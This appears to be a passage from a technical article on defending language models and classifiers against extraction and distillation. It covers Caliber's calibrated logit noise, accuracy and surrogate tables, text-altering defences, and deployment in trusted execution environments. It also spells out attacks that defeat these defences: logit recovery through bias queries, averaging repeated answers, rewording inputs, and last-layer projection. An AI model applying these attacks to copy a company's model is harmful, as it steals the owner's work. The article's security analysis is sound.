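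The attack still works when the API withholds log probabilities, but it needs more queries. The attacker can adjust a token's bias until the model just starts to choose that token, which reveals its logit. The best version of this attack took 3.7 queries per logit, compared with 0.25 when the API returned log probabilities.

### From a target accuracy to a noise level

The same noise affects some models far more than others. Noise of size 1 will rarely change a model's answer if its top logit usually leads the next by 10, but will change many answers if the lead is usually 0.5.

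*Caliber* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) allows for this by measuring the noise relative to the model's usual lead. It is designed for APIs that return scores, and it adds noise only for accounts that a detector has flagged as suspicious, so everyone else gets the exact scores.

The company first runs the model on about 2,000 test questions and finds S, the median gap between the top two logits. If the noise has standard deviation σ, its normalised size is

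v = σ² / S²

The company then tries several noise levels and fits a curve to the results:

Ã = c + (1 − c) / (1 + (v/v₅₀)^p)

Here Ã is accuracy on a scale where 1 is the original model and 0 is guessing. The constant c is the part that remains under very heavy noise, v₅₀ is the noise that removes half of the rest, and p sets how steeply accuracy falls. Solving for v gives the noise needed for any target:

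v = v₅₀ × ((1 − Ã) / (Ã − c))^(1/p)

The image classifier ResNet-56 scores 69.3% on CIFAR-100, where guessing scores 1%. The team's published noise levels for six accuracy targets fit a curve with c = 0, p = 1.10 and v₅₀S² = 29.2. Suppose the company wants to lower accuracy to 50%.

1. On the rescaled axis, the target is Ã = (50 − 1) / (69.3 − 1) = 0.717.
2. The fraction in the formula is (1 − 0.717) / 0.717 = 0.394.
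3. Raising it to the power 1/1.10 gives 0.429.
4. Multiplying by 29.2 gives σ² = 12.5, so σ is 3.54.

With noise of that size, the team measured an accuracy of 50.0%.

The method also worked well on eight language models with 7 to 14 billion weights, tested on multiple-choice questions from MMLU. The team aimed for 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% of each model's original accuracy and missed by 1.4% of the target on average and 3.4% at worst. All eight models were more accurate than intended at the 90% target and less accurate than intended at the 70% target, so the real curve has a slightly different shape. For Qwen2.5-7B, the 90% target was an accuracy of 64.4%, and the result was about 66.2%.

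A company can avoid fitting a curve to a new model by reusing one fitted to other models and measuring only S. This raised the average error on MMLU to 8.2%, and to between 11% and 13% for the Qwen models.

The drop in accuracy also understates how much the noise changes the answers customers get. At the setting that kept 75% of the original accuracy on MMLU, the noise changed 39% of the answers. Many of those answers were already wrong, so changing them didn't lower the score.

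### What a surrogate learns from noisy scores

To test Caliber against distillation, Wang and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B as the victim and trained three smaller Qwen models on its scores for 12,042 questions. They then tested every model on 2,000 other questions. In the table, mild, medium and heavy noise are the settings meant to keep 95%, 85% and 75% of the victim's accuracy.

| Model | Before training | No noise | Mild noise | Medium noise | Heavy noise |
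|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | – | 72.0% | 68.2% | 61.2% | 53.1% |
| Surrogate, 0.5 billion weights | 44.1% | 51.1% | 48.9% | 48.3% | 46.4% |
| Surrogate, 1.5 billion weights | 59.0% | 62.1% | 61.7% | 60.0% | 58.6% |
| Surrogate, 3 billion weights | 64.2% | 67.8% | 67.9% | 65.7% | 62.9% |

Each surrogate's accuracy before training is its black-box floor. Under heavy noise, the two larger surrogates fell below that floor after training, so the thief would have done better not to train them, which is the most a defence against distillation can achieve.

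But distillation had added only 3.6 points to the largest surrogate's score, and the heavy noise that removed this gain lowered the victim's score by 18.9 points. A thief could still use the surrogate as it was before distillation, which scored 64.2%, while users of the noisy API would get 53.1%. Under mild noise, the victim lost 3.8 points and the largest surrogate lost nothing. With 2,000 questions, differences of a point or two could be chance, though the team considers the drop from no noise to heavy noise too large to be chance.

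Noise harms surrogates less than customers because surrogates learn from thousands of noisy answers. The noise raises an output score as often as it lowers it, so much of it cancels out over the training data. Customers don't benefit from this averaging because they have to act on each answer separately. In a similar test on images, noise lowered the victim model's test score from 64.0% to 47.2%, while three surrogates trained on its noisy answers scored between 49% and 52%.

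With an API, this loss affects only flagged accounts, so the harm to honest customers depends on the detector. Liu and colleagues tested three detectors on batches of 50 queries. Two caught every batch from QEDKS, an attack that generates its own questions from templates and follow-ups. None caught more than 5% of the batches from SeqKD, which drew most of its questions from real chat logs. One detector flagged one of the four honest batches. The defense may therefore give exact scores to a thief who asks ordinary questions and add noise to an honest customer's scores.

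A thief can also spread the queries over many accounts. Wang and colleagues cite a report from the AI company Anthropic that people trying to copy its Claude models used about 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million exchanges, an average of about 670 per account.

### Averaging the noise away

If the API adds fresh noise each time, a thief can ask the same question repeatedly and average the scores. Averaging M answers divides the variance of the noise by M, so v becomes v/M. To reduce the noise to a level v_use, the thief needs

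M ≥ v / v_use

Reducing v from 1 to 0.05 therefore takes at least 1/0.05 = 20 queries for each input. For the 12,042 questions in the distillation test, that would be 240,840 queries. Wang and colleagues prove that no other way of combining the repeated answers does better in the worst case.

The bound applies to recovering the exact scores for one input, not to extracting a whole model, because a thief can train a surrogate on noisy scores without removing the noise from any of them. The team says a lower bound on the queries needed for extraction is still an open problem.

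They also ran the averaging attack on an image classifier, at the setting that kept 75% of the victim's accuracy.

| Queries per image | Surrogate's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% |
| 2 | 54.3% |
| 4 | 56.9% |
| 8 | 59.2% |
| 16 | 60.4% |
| No noise | 60.5% |

The thief got more than half of the lost accuracy back with four queries per image and nearly all of it with sixteen.

Caliber can calculate the noise from the input, so that the same question always gets the same noise and repeating it doesn't help the thief. With this change, the surrogate stayed at 50.3% after 16 queries per image. But the thief can still get new noise by rewording a question or changing a detail that doesn't matter. In the loan example, adding one pound to an applicant's income would probably be enough.

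The proof also assumes that every combination of logits is possible, which is false for a language model that returns all its logits. Llama-3-8B produces about 128,000 logits from 4,096 internal values, so the real logits can vary in only 4,096 directions, while independent noise spreads evenly over all 128,000. A thief who knows the last layer can discard everything outside those 4,096 directions and remove about 97% of the noise variance with a single query. That would reduce v from 1 to about 0.03, which is lower than averaging 20 answers would achieve.

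The public checkpoint gives the thief nearly the right last layer for this attack. Neither Carlini's team nor Caliber's tested it, and it would not work against an API that returns only a few scores. But it is a good reason not to return the full list of scores, with or without noise.

### Noise in written answers

Caliber's language model tests used multiple-choice questions, so they do not show how noise affects long written answers, where errors can build up.

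The best evidence comes from *AI Model Modulation with Logits Redistribution* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the kind of noise that Caliber uses. The method is meant to let a company offer free and paid versions of one model by adding noise to the free version's logits. With noise of standard deviation 1.6, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the GSM8K maths problems fell from 80.74% to 59.36%. At the highest noise level tested, it fell to 2.12%. The text stayed grammatical but became wordy and repetitive, so a customer might not realise that the answers had become less reliable.

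The researchers did not train surrogates on this text, so the experiment does not show how much a thief would lose. There is some reason to expect the loss to be small. Chatbots often choose each token at random according to its probability, which is equivalent to adding a particular type of noise, with a standard deviation of about 1.28, to every logit and choosing the token with the highest total. Developers routinely train models on text produced this way.

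### Changing the answers instead of the scores

Other defences change the text itself to make it less useful for training. In their October 2026 benchmark, Liu and colleagues compared three of them:

- ADS uses a stand-in for the thief's model to choose tokens that should make training less effective.
- DOGe retrains the victim's last layer for the same purpose.
- Trace Rewriting has a language model rewrite each answer before the customer sees it.

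The team tested each defence against three attacks: SeqKD, QEDKS and SODA. Each attack made 1,000 queries to a victim model with 72 billion weights and used the answers to train a surrogate with 7 billion. SODA trains the surrogate to prefer the victim's answers to its own. The table shows how each defence changed the surrogate's average accuracy on six tasks, in percentage points.

| Attack | Accuracy with no defence | ADS | DOGe | Trace Rewriting |
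|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 57.62% | −0.83 | −1.07 | −0.34 |
| QEDKS | 63.34% | −3.51 | +0.43 | −0.78 |
| SODA | 57.68% | +0.58 | −0.20 | −0.59 |

Only one of the nine combinations lowered accuracy by more than about a point, and two raised it. ADS was the most effective defence against QEDKS and the least effective against SODA. A company that tested ADS only against QEDKS would greatly overestimate its protection against other attacks.

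Changes of a fraction of a point may be due to chance, since the team trained only one surrogate for each combination. The results don't show how much the defences worsened answers for honest customers. The victim returned only text, so the benchmark did not test adding noise to the scores.

### On a device the thief owns

Caliber adds noise only to flagged accounts, so most customers get unaltered answers. When the model runs on the bank's own machine, the company has no separate accounts to flag and normally sees none of the queries. The TEE could run a detector, but the bank's normal business and an attempt to copy the loan model might both look like a long series of loan applications. The company would therefore have to add noise to every answer.

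Caliber's results make adding noise hard to justify. The team tested six surrogates, three for language and three for images, at three noise levels each. In all 18 cases, the victim's accuracy fell by more percentage points than the surrogate's. If the company cares equally about the two losses, the noise does more harm than good even when theft is certain.

Repeated queries are also cheaper on a device. An API provider can charge for each query and limit how many a customer sends. A thief who owns the machine needs only electricity and computing time. At one second per query, the 240,840 queries in the earlier example would take less than three days.

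The TEE must also add the noise where the thief can't see the original logits. If an ordinary GPU calculates the logits, the thief can read them before the TEE changes them. The TEE must also hide the values entering the last layer, because a thief who can read them can multiply them by the public checkpoint's last layer. If the TEE gives repeated inputs the same noise, it also needs a secret key, or the thief could calculate the noise and subtract it.

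Adding the noise takes little computation because it needs only one random number per logit. Protecting the last layer takes more because the layer is large. In Llama-3-8B, it contains about 525 million weights, or 6.5% of the model. A company that already shields or masks the whole model has done most of this work, but one that leaves the last layer exposed would have to change its design.

The company could return only the final decision and keep the scores inside the TEE. A bank that needs only "approve" or "decline" would lose nothing, and the thief would have no scores to average. But this may not make distillation much harder. In Caliber's image tests, surrogates trained on the victim's exact labels reached 60.5%, the same as those trained on its exact scores.

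Limiting the number of answers per day would slow the thief without making any answer less accurate. If the bank decides 200 loans a day and the TEE allows only that many answers, collecting 12,042 answers would take about two months. The bank would still get them all just by recording its own loan decisions.
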